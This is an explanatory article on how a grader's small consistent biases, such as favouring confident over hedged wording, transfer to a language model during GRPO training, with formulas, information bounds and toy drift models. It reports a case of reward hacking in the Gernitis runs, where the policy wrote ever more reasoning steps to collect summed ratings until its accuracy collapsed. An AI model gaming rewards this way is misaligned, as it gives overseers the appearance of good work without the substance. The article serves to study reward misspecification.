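# How a grader's consistent biases accumulate over reinforcement-learning episodes

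## Reinforcement learning from a grader's scores

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of worked examples. The model produces an output, a grader gives it a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use reinforcement learning late in training, once a model can write fluently, to improve how the model follows instructions, reasons through mathematics or talks with users.

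The model being trained is usually called the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for any prompt. The grader may be a person, a second language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which is a network that learns from people's comparisons of paired responses to give a single response a numerical score. An episode is one sampled output together with its score, and a training run consists of thousands to millions of episodes.

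A grader's scores rarely measure task performance perfectly. A grader meant to check answers for correctness may also slightly favor answers that sound confident. This unintended preference barely affects any one score, but the policy may still learn it because of how each training step uses the scores.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to do mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) describe GRPO and language-model judges as two methods now used for much of this late stage of training.

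A GRPO step starts from a prompt. The policy samples several outputs to it, which differ because sampling is random, and the grader scores each one. The procedure then compares every score with the average of its group. The difference, after some rescaling, is the output's advantage. An output with a positive advantage becomes more probable and an output with a negative advantage becomes less so. In slightly simplified notation, the update that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out is

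Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the output, π(y | x) the probability that the policy gives to y, θ the model's weights, A the advantage and α the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of every step. The gradient term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make y more likely. That direction comes from the output's text. The score decides only whether the weights move along it or against it, and how far.

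GRPO computes the advantage of output i in a group of G outputs as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

with r for the scores and std for their standard deviation. Every token of the output receives the same advantage, so the update does not single out the phrase that earned the score.

A judge scores eight sampled answers to a factual question on a scale from 1 to 10, giving them 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 2. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the answer that scored 9 has an advantage of (9 − 5)/2 = +2 and the answer that scored 2 has an advantage of −1.5. The two answers that scored 5 have an advantage of zero and contribute nothing to the update. Now suppose the judge adds 0.4 of a point for confident wording, which four of the eight answers have.

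| Wording | Score without the bonus | Advantage | Score with the bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confident | 9 | +2.00 | 9.4 | +2.09 |
| hedged | 7 | +1.00 | 7.0 | +0.90 |
| confident | 5 | 0.00 | 5.4 | +0.10 |
| hedged | 5 | 0.00 | 5.0 | −0.10 |
| confident | 4 | −0.50 | 4.4 | −0.40 |
| hedged | 4 | −0.50 | 4.0 | −0.60 |
| hedged | 4 | −0.50 | 4.0 | −0.60 |
| confident | 2 | −1.50 | 2.4 | −1.39 |

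The bonus raises the mean to 5.2, so each confident answer gains 0.2 relative to the mean and each hedged answer loses 0.2. After the division, this raises or lowers each advantage by about 0.1. The best answer still ranks highest and the worst lowest, but the update now favours the confident one of the two equally good answers worth 5.

If all eight answers had sounded confident, the bonus would have raised every score and the mean by the same amount, leaving the advantages unchanged. A grader can reward only differences that appear among the policy's own samples. But when the samples differ in nothing else, a small preference gets a lot of weight. If all eight answers are worth 5 and half of them are confident, the scores are 5.4 and 5.0, the standard deviation is 0.2, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The confident answers then get as large an advantage as a 7 did in the mixed group. Lambert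 notes that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts whose scores vary little, and that a variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Dr. GRPO would give advantages of +0.2 and −0.2 here. A grader with no preference for confidence would have scored the eight answers equally, and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that all advantages are then zero and learning stalls. With the biased grader, the policy learns confident wording even though all eight answers are equally good.

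Clipping and the KL penalty limit how far the policy can move. Clipping cuts off the gradient once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio in the direction the advantage favours. The KL penalty is a term in the training objective that penalises the policy for moving away from a reference distribution, normally the one it started from. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL coefficient of 0.04, a learning rate of one millionth and 64 outputs per question. According to Lambert, many recipes for training models to reason now omit the KL penalty.

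### What a score gets wrong

One can write the score that a grader gives to output y as a sum:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b · f(y) + u(x, y) + ε

Here q is the quality that the task is about, and the other terms are errors. The term b · f(y) is the consistent bias. f(y) is 1 if the output has some feature, such as confident wording, and 0 otherwise, while b keeps the same sign and roughly the same size across prompts and throughout the run. The term u(x, y) is an error that is fixed for each pair of prompt and output but has no consistent direction across prompts. The noise, ε, takes a new value at each scoring and averages to zero over many scorings.

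Confident wording is a realistic example of a feature that a grader may consistently favor. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models, now old, as judges of answers that people had already checked for correctness. Some versions of the answers included added phrases such as "I'm not sure", which left the answer itself unchanged. Of 844 correct answers written by GPT-4, Llama-3-8B-Instruct accepted 95.0% in plain form and 47.8% with the hedge. It switched from acceptance to rejection on 47.3% of them and from rejection to acceptance on 0.1%, whereas noise would have produced switches in both directions. A larger judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, went only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges based their decisions on correctness. Phrases of certainty also slightly lowered the smaller judge's acceptance rate, to 90.1%, so its preference was strictly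 for plain or confident wording over hedged wording.

Some grading errors are tied to one prompt. If a judge has the wrong date for a historical event, it will mark down correct answers every time that question comes up, for as long as training lasts. Other questions are unaffected, or suffer from unrelated mistakes that push training in other directions. Scores can also vary because of noise. A judge that samples its verdicts at random may give the same answer 7 on one reading and 6 on the next.

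Specialists in educational measurement have long divided human raters' errors in similar ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay markers, draws on a model that separates a rater's severity from the examinee's ability and the task's difficulty. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) uses separate terms for each rater's systematic bias, the interaction between rater and subject, and random error. GRPO cancels any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If a judge marks every answer a point too low, the group mean also falls by a point and the advantages don't change. Only errors that differ between answers in a group reach the policy, which is why the bias term above is tied to a feature of the output.

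*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by language models, shows that a judge's fixed quirks about an answer can't be separated from its run-to-run noise if the answer is scored only once, and its design scores everything three times. But repeated scoring doesn't reveal every error. In a pilot described in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge scored 20 responses twice and no score changed, giving a reliability coefficient of 1.000. Any judge that repeated its scores exactly would get the same coefficient, even if it was wrong in the same way every time. Rescoring with the same instructions captures only the randomness of sampling, not the error that comes from how the instructions are worded.

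*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), where a model predicts the scores used in training, uses a simpler division between noise and a bias that "survives averaging". By that definition, the wrong date and the preference for confident wording are both biases, since neither goes away however often the judge rescores an answer. Their effects differ over a run with many prompts, because only the preference for confident wording keeps pushing in the same direction.

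*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), discusses errors that human raters make consistently in one direction on a class of prompts, and that matter less outside it. The paper argues that neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random mislabelling, but that a reward model is likely to learn these consistent errors and pass them on to the policy.

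### Value transfer

Value transfer is a lasting shift of the policy toward a preference of the grader that the task does not require. For example, a value has transferred if the rubric requires correct answers and the policy starts to sound more confident because the judge prefers confidence. Becoming polite under a rubric that requires politeness does not count, since that is the intended result of training. "Value" here covers preferences in wording as well as dispositions such as harshness. Kim and Choi trained small models under judges with a hidden preference for a certain animal or manner, and they call the preference conveyed by the scores an "incidental preference".

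During GRPO, a policy changes not only in response to the grader's bias but also because it learns the required format, sharpens toward its own typical outputs, and drifts through random sampling. If it sounds more confident after training, the grader may not be the cause. A comparison run under a grader with a different preference helps to show whether it is.

Kim and Choi also give an expression for what one step does to a preference. Let B be any measure of the policy's preference, for instance how much more readily it names one animal than another as its favourite. To first order,

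ΔB ≈ α · Σ Aᵢ · kᵢ

where the sum runs over the outputs in the step and kᵢ is the rate at which the log-probability of output i would rise if the weights moved in the direction that increases B. The grader has a hand only in the advantages. If the outputs it scores highly tend to be those with positive k, then B goes up, and nothing in the formula requires those outputs to mention the preference at all. The expression is a guide to the first step and no more, since the optimizer rescales the gradient in practice and the policy, with its k values, changes as training proceeds.

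### Scores and demonstrations

The main alternative to a score is a demonstration, where a teacher, human or machine, writes an output and the model learns to reproduce it. *DeepSeekMath* describes both methods with one formula, in which the update is always the gradient of the log-probability of some text, multiplied by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, which is training on demonstrations, the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the text comes from the policy and the coefficient depends on the score. A demonstration therefore brings the teacher's own words into the update, along with whatever habits they contain, while Kim and Choi stress that nothing a judge writes enters the update.

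*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns the result of each game but not which moves decided it. It compares learning from demonstrations to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but arise in positions that a novice seldom reaches. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own output, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher model grades every token, as a coach might rate every move.

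A score can only reweight what the policy already produces, which usually includes the wording and tone a grader favors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO made its model's majority vote over many samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. This is one model on mathematics problems, but the result is consistent with training that shifts probability among answers the model could already produce.

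*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances language models express across stages of training and found that training on demonstrations largely set them. Later training on widely used datasets of preferred and rejected responses barely changed those stances, because the two responses in each pair expressed similar values. Pairs built to differ more in their values did shift the stances. These pairs came from fixed datasets rather than from a grader scoring fresh outputs, but the same reasoning applies as with the group of eight, since a preference for a trait can affect training only when the responses differ in that trait.

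Scores seem to carry much less information than supervised training data. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that an episode of policy-gradient training supplies a roughly constant amount of information, one bit in its worked example, while supervised learning supplies an amount that grows with the number of tokens. Estimates like this have already led to one wrong prediction. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that they imply fine-tuning a model on its own successful outputs should easily beat reinforcement learning, but in practice it does worse. A full description of a grader's values would take far more than one bit, which raises the question of whether receiving about one bit per episode limits how much of those values the policy absorbs.

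## How much information a run of rewards can carry

The figure of one bit per episode comes from research on efficient ways to fine-tune large models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices, which together form an adapter. The adapter's rank is the width of these matrices. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights, a rank-1 adapter has about three million.

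Thinking Machines compared adapters of many ranks with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. When models learned from demonstrations, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with correctness as the reward, even a rank-1 adapter at its best learning rate reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH. In longer runs on a larger, harder problem set, small adapters, large adapters and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically.

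Thinking Machines had expected this based on a count of bits. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each, so if every answer yields one bit, the run supplies 320,000 bits. Earlier research had found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, so the rank-1 adapter can hold about six million bits, nearly twenty times the supply. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, went through 10,400 steps of 32 questions with 16 answers each. That is 5.3 million episodes and, on the same assumption, 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that run too. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library of training code, has since suggested small ranks for reinforcement learning because an episode yields roughly one bit.

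*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares that bit with the length of the output that earns it. In pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, each token can supply up to 16 bits at first and perhaps 3 once the model predicts well. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Ord estimates that switching from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

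If this argument extends from skills to values, a policy trained on scores alone should pick up little of what the grader prefers, and a badly chosen grader should do less harm than a badly chosen teacher. Neither Thinking Machines nor Ord draws that conclusion. They are interested in how large an adapter has to be and how efficiently reinforcement learning uses computing power. The conclusion seems to follow from their premises, but whether it does depends on what the bit count measures.

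### What one score can carry

A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only if both results are equally likely beforehand. If the policy passes with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, a quantity known as the entropy. It is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1 and 0.08 at p = 0.01. When almost every attempt fails, one more failure is no surprise. Demonstrations behave differently. If the policy finds the right answer 1% of the time, showing it that answer supplies log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, about eighty times the average for a reward.

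When only 1% of outputs pass, about 92% of GRPO groups of eight contain no correct output and leave the weights unchanged. A rare success carries more information than a common one, and it also causes a larger step. If one output in eight passes, its advantage is 2.6, compared with 1 for each passing output when half the group passes.

Graded scores and rankings can carry more than one bit.

| What the grader returns | Most it can carry per output |
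|---|---|
| pass or fail, when 50% pass | 1 bit |
| pass or fail, when 1% pass | 0.08 bits |
| a ranking of eight outputs without ties | 1.9 bits |
| a whole number from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits |
| a 32-bit number | 32 bits |

Eight outputs can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 ways, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 40,320 = 15.3 bits, or 1.9 bits per output. A score on the ten-point scale carries 3.3 bits only if the grader uses all ten scores equally often. The judge in the earlier example gave three of its eight answers a 4 and two a 5. If those frequencies were typical, each score would carry about 2.2 bits. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from the finely graded reward in the last row.

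*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) reports a bound from an article by Yingru Li of log₂ B bits per episode, where B is the batch size. Thinking Machines uses the same expression, but defines B as the number of distinct values the advantage can take. The difference matters when adding up the information in a run. With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of eight, an output's advantage depends on its own result and on how many others passed. It can take 15 values, which allows nearly 4 bits. But the eight pass-or-fail results together can't carry more than 8 bits, so multiplying the 4 bits by eight outputs would count the same information several times.

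The count of 320,000 bits for the MATH run is an overestimate for a similar reason. Suppose a checker passes an output only if its final answer matches the single correct one. The 32 sampled answers to a problem contain at most 32 different final answers, and either one of these is correct or none is, which makes at most 33 possibilities. The 32 rewards therefore carry at most log₂ 33, or about 5 bits, about the correct answer, which comes to about 50,000 bits for 10,000 problems. A language model that judges wording as well as correctness does not have this limit, because it can give different scores to two outputs with the same final answer.

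Thinking Machines claims the limit of one bit per episode only for policy-gradient methods that receive a single reward at the end, and notes that an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment might take in much more information. According to Lu's summary, separate advantages for each time step also raise the limit.

### Adding up a run

To count bits of information, we have to specify what the information is about. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) discusses which information an agent should seek out and which it should retain to learn from less data. For value transfer, the relevant information is about the grader. Suppose a developer might have used any of several graders. Let V be the values of the grader used, and let W be the policy's weights at the end of training. The mutual information I(V; W) is the number of bits by which knowing W reduces uncertainty about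 V. If it is zero, examining the trained policy reveals nothing about the grader's values.

Thinking Machines uses the update rule given earlier to derive a bound on how much information one episode can carry about the grader. The policy draws the output from its current weights, so once those weights are known, the output adds nothing about the grader. Any new information about the grader has to come through the advantage, which can't carry more bits than its entropy.

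The same reasoning extends to a run of N episodes. Write W₀ for the starting weights, yₜ for the output in episode t and rₜ for its score. Training computes the final weights from the starting weights, the outputs and the scores, together with prompts and random choices that do not depend on the grader. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on data can add information about where the data came from,

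I(V; W | W₀) ≤ I(V; y₁, r₁, …, y_N, r_N | W₀)

The chain rule then splits the right-hand side into one term for each output and one for each score, each measured given everything that came before. The terms for the outputs are zero, for the reason that applies to a single episode. Only the scores remain:

I(V; W | W₀) ≤ Σ I(V; rₜ | yₜ, earlier episodes) ≤ Σ H(rₜ | yₜ, earlier episodes)

For pass-or-fail rewards, every term in the last sum is at most 1, so the total is at most N bits.

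This holds for any model size and output length. A 10,000-token output contains thousands of random choices that leave traces in the weights, but those choices come from the policy and carry no information about the grader.

The bound requires that the grader influence training only through its scores. If engineers read the grader's written comments and change the training data in response, the comments carry additional information that the bound does not count. The bound also covers only what the run adds to the starting weights. If the grader and the policy descend from the same pretrained model, they may share preferences before the first episode, and the bound excludes those.

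Because the bound is a sum, it grows with the length of the run and soon becomes large. Picking one trait out of a million takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). The MATH run's 320,000 bits would be enough for 16,000 such choices, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits would be enough for more than 260,000. Thinking Machines estimates that the text in training datasets contains around one bit per token for a language model. At that rate, 320,000 bits is the information in a text of 320,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels. The bound for a modest mathematics run would therefore be large enough for a very thorough description of a grader's values.

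Twenty bits can pick out a trait only because the policy can already express it. Pretraining has taught the policy ways of being cautious, flattering, blunt or pedantic, so the scores only have to indicate which one the grader favours, without describing it in full. Specifying a value the policy could not already express would take many more bits.

### A weak preference

Scores mostly reflect the quality of the work, so only a small part of each bit concerns the grader's incidental preferences. Suppose that a grader passes half of all outputs and has some attitude to confident wording. If it likes confidence, it passes confident outputs with probability 0.51, and if it dislikes confidence, with probability 0.49. Before the run, either attitude is equally likely. The score of one confident output then carries

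1 − H(0.51) ≈ 0.0003 bits

about which attitude the grader has. It takes about 3,500 such episodes before the ceiling on what the scores can reveal reaches one bit.

Even then the question may not be settled, because the bound is the most information the scores could provide. Someone who counted passes and failures would identify the grader's attitude correctly about 88% of the time after 3,500 episodes and about 99% after 13,500. A stronger preference takes far fewer episodes to detect, because the information rises with the square of the shift. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, about 35 episodes would supply one bit.

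Finding one weakly favoured trait among a million takes more episodes. If each trait appears in about half of the outputs and the favoured one shifts the pass rate by the same 0.01, getting the 20 bits needed to identify it takes at least 69,000 episodes. That is about 1.3% of the episodes in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run.

The same episodes can reveal many of a grader's weak preferences at once. If outputs vary independently in a hundred traits, such as length, formality and use of examples, and the grader's preference for or against each trait shifts the pass rate by 0.01, then each score carries roughly 0.0003 bits about each preference. That adds up to 0.03 bits, well under the one bit that a pass/fail score can carry. After 13,500 episodes, a careful observer could tell with 99% confidence whether the grader favors or penalizes any one of the traits.

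These figures are upper limits that apply when the learner makes the best possible use of the scores. Training by gradient steps may learn much less from them, and Ord gives the same warning about his own estimates. For a safety argument, though, an upper limit is useful only if it is low. A run of a few dozen episodes supplies only a few dozen bits, so it couldn't convey a long list of arbitrary preferences. Language-model training runs are thousands of times longer, so the limit doesn't rule this out for them.

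### How far the policy moves

Mutual information, unlike the movement of the weights, depends on how uncertain one was about the grader before the run. If only one grader is available and everyone knows it prefers confident wording, V is certain from the start, and I(V; W) is zero however long training lasts. But the preference still raises the advantages of confident outputs relative to the others in every group with both kinds of wording. The policy could go from sounding confident half the time to always sounding confident while I(V; W) stays at zero.

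Whether the grader likes or dislikes confidence is one bit of information. Once the early scores have made the preference clear, later scores add almost no information about it. They still move the policy, because an update does not shrink when the grader's preference is predictable. The policy stops moving in that direction when its samples no longer differ in confidence, or earlier if the KL penalty balances the effect of the scores.

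The KL penalty can cause confusion here because people also measure KL divergence in bits. A policy whose confidence in its outputs rises from 50% to 99% has moved by 0.92 bits per output. This is a distance between two probability distributions, and it would be the same however many preferences the grader had and whether or not anyone knew about them.

The bit count therefore limits how many distinct values a run can convey, but not how far the policy moves along any one of them. A short run with few bits gives a developer some reassurance that the policy won't absorb a detailed and idiosyncratic set of opinions, but none that it won't become much too confident, since that requires only one bit and enough updates in the same direction.

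Ord makes a similar distinction for skills. His best guess about why reinforcement learning has succeeded on so few bits is that it makes a system very capable in a narrow area, and that the shortage of information shows up as a lack of breadth. His example is DeepMind's game-playing systems, one of which was superhuman at Go but couldn't have played tic-tac-toe against a child. If he is right, training on scores is more likely to produce a few strongly exaggerated preferences than a faithful copy of everything the grader values.

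### Learning with almost no storage

If reinforcement learning needs few bits, it should improve a policy even when very few parameters can be trained. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, using an adapter that spreads a short list of trained numbers, or even a single one, across the model's layers through fixed random matrices. With 13 trained numbers, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and with 120 it reached 95%. Training on demonstrations with adapters of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%.

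The finished adapter consists of thirteen two-byte numbers, so it can carry at most 208 bits of information about the grader, however long the run. The run had 90,000 episodes (7,500 problems, four samples for each, and three passes), so the adapter could retain at most one bit for every 430 episodes. But 208 bits are enough to pick ten traits from a list of a million, so even an adapter this small has room for several of a grader's preferences.

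The jump from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much the model learned about mathematics. In another training and testing setup that Morris and colleagues used, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. The adapter raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks in that setup from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Llama models improved much less than Qwen models, and barely at all with fewer than five trained numbers. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, and they limit their findings to mathematics.

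They tentatively suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Many grader biases also concern style, including the preference for plain over hedged wording described earlier. If 26 bytes can hold a change of style that improves the model's mathematics, they may also be able to hold one that only pleases the grader, although the experiment didn't test this.

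Morris and colleagues also propose an explanation for why so few bits are enough. A demonstration doesn't indicate which of its features matter for the task, so a model trained on it has to absorb them all. A model trained on rewards receives scores for many of its own outputs. Over repeated sampling, features connected with the reward keep appearing alongside high scores, while the effects of unrelated features cancel out. This explanation assumes that whatever correlates with the reward is useful for the task, which is reasonable for the exact-match checker in their experiments. But if a judge is biased toward confident wording, that wording also correlates with the reward. Training can't separate it from the features that make an answer correct, so the model would learn both.

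*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested whether richer rewards require larger adapters, as they should if the number of bits in the reward determined how large an adapter has to be. It used 54 short runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Some runs gave one correctness reward per answer, some scored each reasoning step, and some scored every token by the probability a larger model assigned it. Rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with all three kinds of reward. With correctness rewards, the two reached 55.0% and 55.3% on held-out problems, up from 37.5% before training. Rank 4 reached only 46.7%, but this was probably chance, since both smaller and larger adapters did better. The evidence is thin, with only 100 test problems and 1,600 episodes per run, and so few pass-or-fail rewards carry too little information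 to fill even the smallest adapter.

In the runs that scored each reasoning step, a reward model rated how plausible each step looked, without access to the correct answer, and the training code added up the ratings. Accuracy first rose to nearly 50%. The policy then wrote more and more steps until it reached the length limit before giving an answer, and accuracy fell to zero. This happened at every adapter rank and under full fine-tuning, within about 80 training steps, or 1,280 episodes. The policy had learned that more steps earn more reward, which takes very few bits to state. Summing the ratings also made the advantages up to nine times larger than normal, which Gernitis compares to a ninefold increase in the learning rate. The runs that scored every token, where the reward was densest, stayed stable. The amount of information in the reward evidently mattered less than what the reward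 favoured and how strongly it pushed the policy.

### What the policy never samples

In one respect, a model that learns from scores does miss information it would get from demonstrations. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how many bits adapters store. They first trained adapters to memorize random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a trained model that predicts one better than chance must have stored something about it. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, which supports Thinking Machines' assumption of two bits.

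Tan and colleagues then trained the same kind of adapter, with 2.2 million parameters, on 2,000 prompts using either demonstrations or GRPO. On three-digit addition, both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. They measured how much better each adapter predicted its own training answers than comparable answers it had not seen, and subtracted the same gap for adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, demonstrations left about 193 bits specific to the training examples, and GRPO left about 57. Both are tiny fractions of the several million bits the adapter could hold.

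In a separate task, the prompts asked for details from personnel records and contained most of the answers. Tan and colleagues also planted some secrets, such as a user's two-digit code, that appeared only as training targets. The adapter trained on demonstrations stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets and 60% in the eight-digit ones. The adapter trained with GRPO stored none of either. It never produced any of the eight-digit secrets, so it never received a reward for one.

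The two-digit codes show how loose the information bound can be. For a code that appeared 64 times in the training set, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers over the run, and between 0 and 10 of them matched. A single match would reveal the whole code to an observer, since the reward confirms it. The rewards therefore carried all 6.6 bits of some codes, but the policy still failed to store them. Each match raised the probability of the right answer only slightly. The number of bits the model would need to encode the right answer fell by 0.10 for codes it never matched and by 0.48 for the code it matched ten times. By Tan and colleagues' measure, storage begins only when the model makes a code more likely than a random guess would, and no code reached that probability.

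Tan and colleagues conclude that the one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the policy rarely gives, but doesn't prevent it from storing answers the policy gives often. They use the addition task as an example of storing frequent answers, because the model already got most sums right and each correct answer earned many rewards. They tested one small model, two synthetic tasks and an exact-match reward, and note that GRPO might store more under other conditions.

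The result suggests that a grader's values are less likely to transfer to a policy when their content is private or unusual. A grader with access to a secret is unlikely to transfer it to a policy that never produces it in an answer. A preference for a common feature can be rewarded much more often. If half of a policy's answers already sound confident, a sample of 1,536 answers contains several hundred chances to reward confident wording, compared with at most ten for a two-digit code.

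## How a consistent bias adds up during training

If a grader scores confident wording slightly too high several hundred times, the policy could stay almost the same or change completely. The outcome depends on how these small pushes combine with the much larger random ones that accompany them. A model with a single feature is enough to work out the main quantities.

### A policy with one feature

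Suppose a policy sounds confident with probability p and hedges with probability 1 − p. Its logit is ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, 2 when p is 0.88 and −2 when p is 0.12. The grader gives each output the score

r = b · f + n

where b · f is the consistent bias, with f again 1 for confident wording and 0 otherwise, and n combines the quality of the answer with the grader's other errors. The model assumes that n has nothing to do with wording, averages to zero and has standard deviation s.

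Let the logit be the only number that training can change. The gradient of the log-probability is then f − p, and one episode changes the logit by

Δℓ = α · (r − r̄) · (f − p)

with the average score r̄ as the baseline. A confident output that scores above average raises the logit, and so does a hedged output that scores below average. On average over the policy's outputs, the effect of n cancels, leaving

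E[Δℓ] = α · b · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) reflects how often the policy's outputs differ in wording. It is largest, at 0.25, when half of the outputs are worded confidently.

Around this average, the noise moves the logit up or down by about α · s · √(p(1 − p)) per episode. Over T episodes in which p hardly changes, the pushes from the bias all point the same way and add up to α · b · p(1 − p) · T. The pushes from the noise partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of T, to about α · s · √(p(1 − p) · T). The two are equal after

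T = s² / (b² · p(1 − p))

episodes. If b is 0.02, s is 1 and p is 0.5, that is 1 / (0.0004 × 0.25) = 10,000 episodes. The bias in this example is only a fiftieth of the normal spread in scores. The table follows it at a learning rate of 0.0001, low enough that p stays fairly close to 0.5.

| Episodes | Shift from the bias (logits) | Typical shift from noise (logits) | Chance that the policy has become more confident |
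|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | almost 100% |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of episodes needed to reach the crossover. For the pass-or-fail grader described earlier, which passes 51% of confident outputs and 49% of hedged ones, s is 0.5 and the crossover comes after 2,500 episodes. This is close to the 3,500 episodes it took for that grader's information bound to reach one bit.

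The learning rate scales the accumulated noise and the accumulated bias equally, so it does not change the number of episodes after which the bias dominates. Lowering it slows the growth of both but does not filter out the grader's bias.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a more general result for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind GRPO. They study agents that practise inside a learned model of their environment, where a second learned model supplies the rewards. Suppose the errors in the rewards average to zero, have a fixed variance, and are independent of one another and of what the agent has done so far. The estimated gradient is then correct on average, and the variance that the errors add falls in proportion to the number of trajectories, or complete attempts at a task. Their Proposition 2 replaces these random errors with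 a fixed bias that depends on the situation and the action. With K trajectories, the expected squared error of the gradient becomes

V / K + ‖∇B‖²

where V is the variance of an estimate from one trajectory and B is the average bonus that the policy collects from the bias. More trajectories shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. In the one-feature model, B is b · p and its gradient is b · p(1 − p), or 0.005 in the example. With 10,000 trajectories, each term comes to 0.000025, which is the same crossover as before.

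The proposition concerns a single gradient estimate for a fixed policy, without standardization or clipping. It shows that the bias remains after averaging at each step, but how far the policy moves over a run depends on how the steps add up. Timor and colleagues also ask how to spend a fixed budget for scores. They find that if scores stay noisy however much is spent on each one, it is best to buy the cheapest and average out the noise over more trajectories. This is good advice only if the cheap grader is no more biased than the expensive one.

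### How far the policy travels

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 10,400 updates, each averaged over 512 outputs. This averaging does not alter the expected change per update, α · b · p(1 − p), but it divides the noise by about 23. With b = 0.02 and s = 1, the accumulated effect of the bias exceeds that of the noise after 20 updates. For the rest of the run the noise is minor, and the average path is a good predictor of where the policy ends up.

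The steps get smaller as p rises, because hedged outputs become rare. If the policy starts at p = 0.5, adding up the steps gives

ℓ + sinh ℓ = α · b · T / 2

where T now counts updates. After 10,400 updates, a learning rate of 1 takes the logit to 5.3, which means that 99.5% of outputs sound confident. A rate of 0.1 takes it to 2.7, or 94%, and a rate of 0.01 to 0.51, or 62%. The grader, its bias and the number of scores are the same in all three runs.

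The toy model's learning rate measures how far the logit moves, while a real optimizer's learning rate applies to the weights, many of which affect the logit at once. Under plain gradient descent, the logit's effective learning rate is the optimizer's rate multiplied by ‖∇ℓ‖², the squared length of the logit's gradient with respect to the weights. If that were 10,000, an optimizer rate of one millionth would correspond to 0.01 in the toy model. The multiplier differs between features and changes during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, note that treating logits as independent parameters is wrong even for a simple neural network, and give one millionth to one ten-thousandth as the typical range of learning rates. The toy model's three rates also span a factor of a hundred, so differences between ordinary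 training recipes could matter as much as the differences between those three runs.

A second toy model represents a network's weights more directly. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on how far a one-layer network with a low-rank adapter can move from its starting distribution. The bound rises with the learning rate, the number of steps and the adapter's rank. It assumes the worst case, in which every step pushes in the same direction, and it becomes uninformative once the policy has moved a long way. Rottman and colleagues also measured larger shifts at higher ranks in short GRPO runs on models with one to three billion weights. A lower-rank adapter may therefore slow the drift somewhat, even though rank hardly affected accuracy in the experiments described earlier.

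### Biases that change direction

So far the grader has favoured confidence by the same amount on every prompt. If the bias is bₓ on prompt x, the policy's general tendency to sound confident moves by

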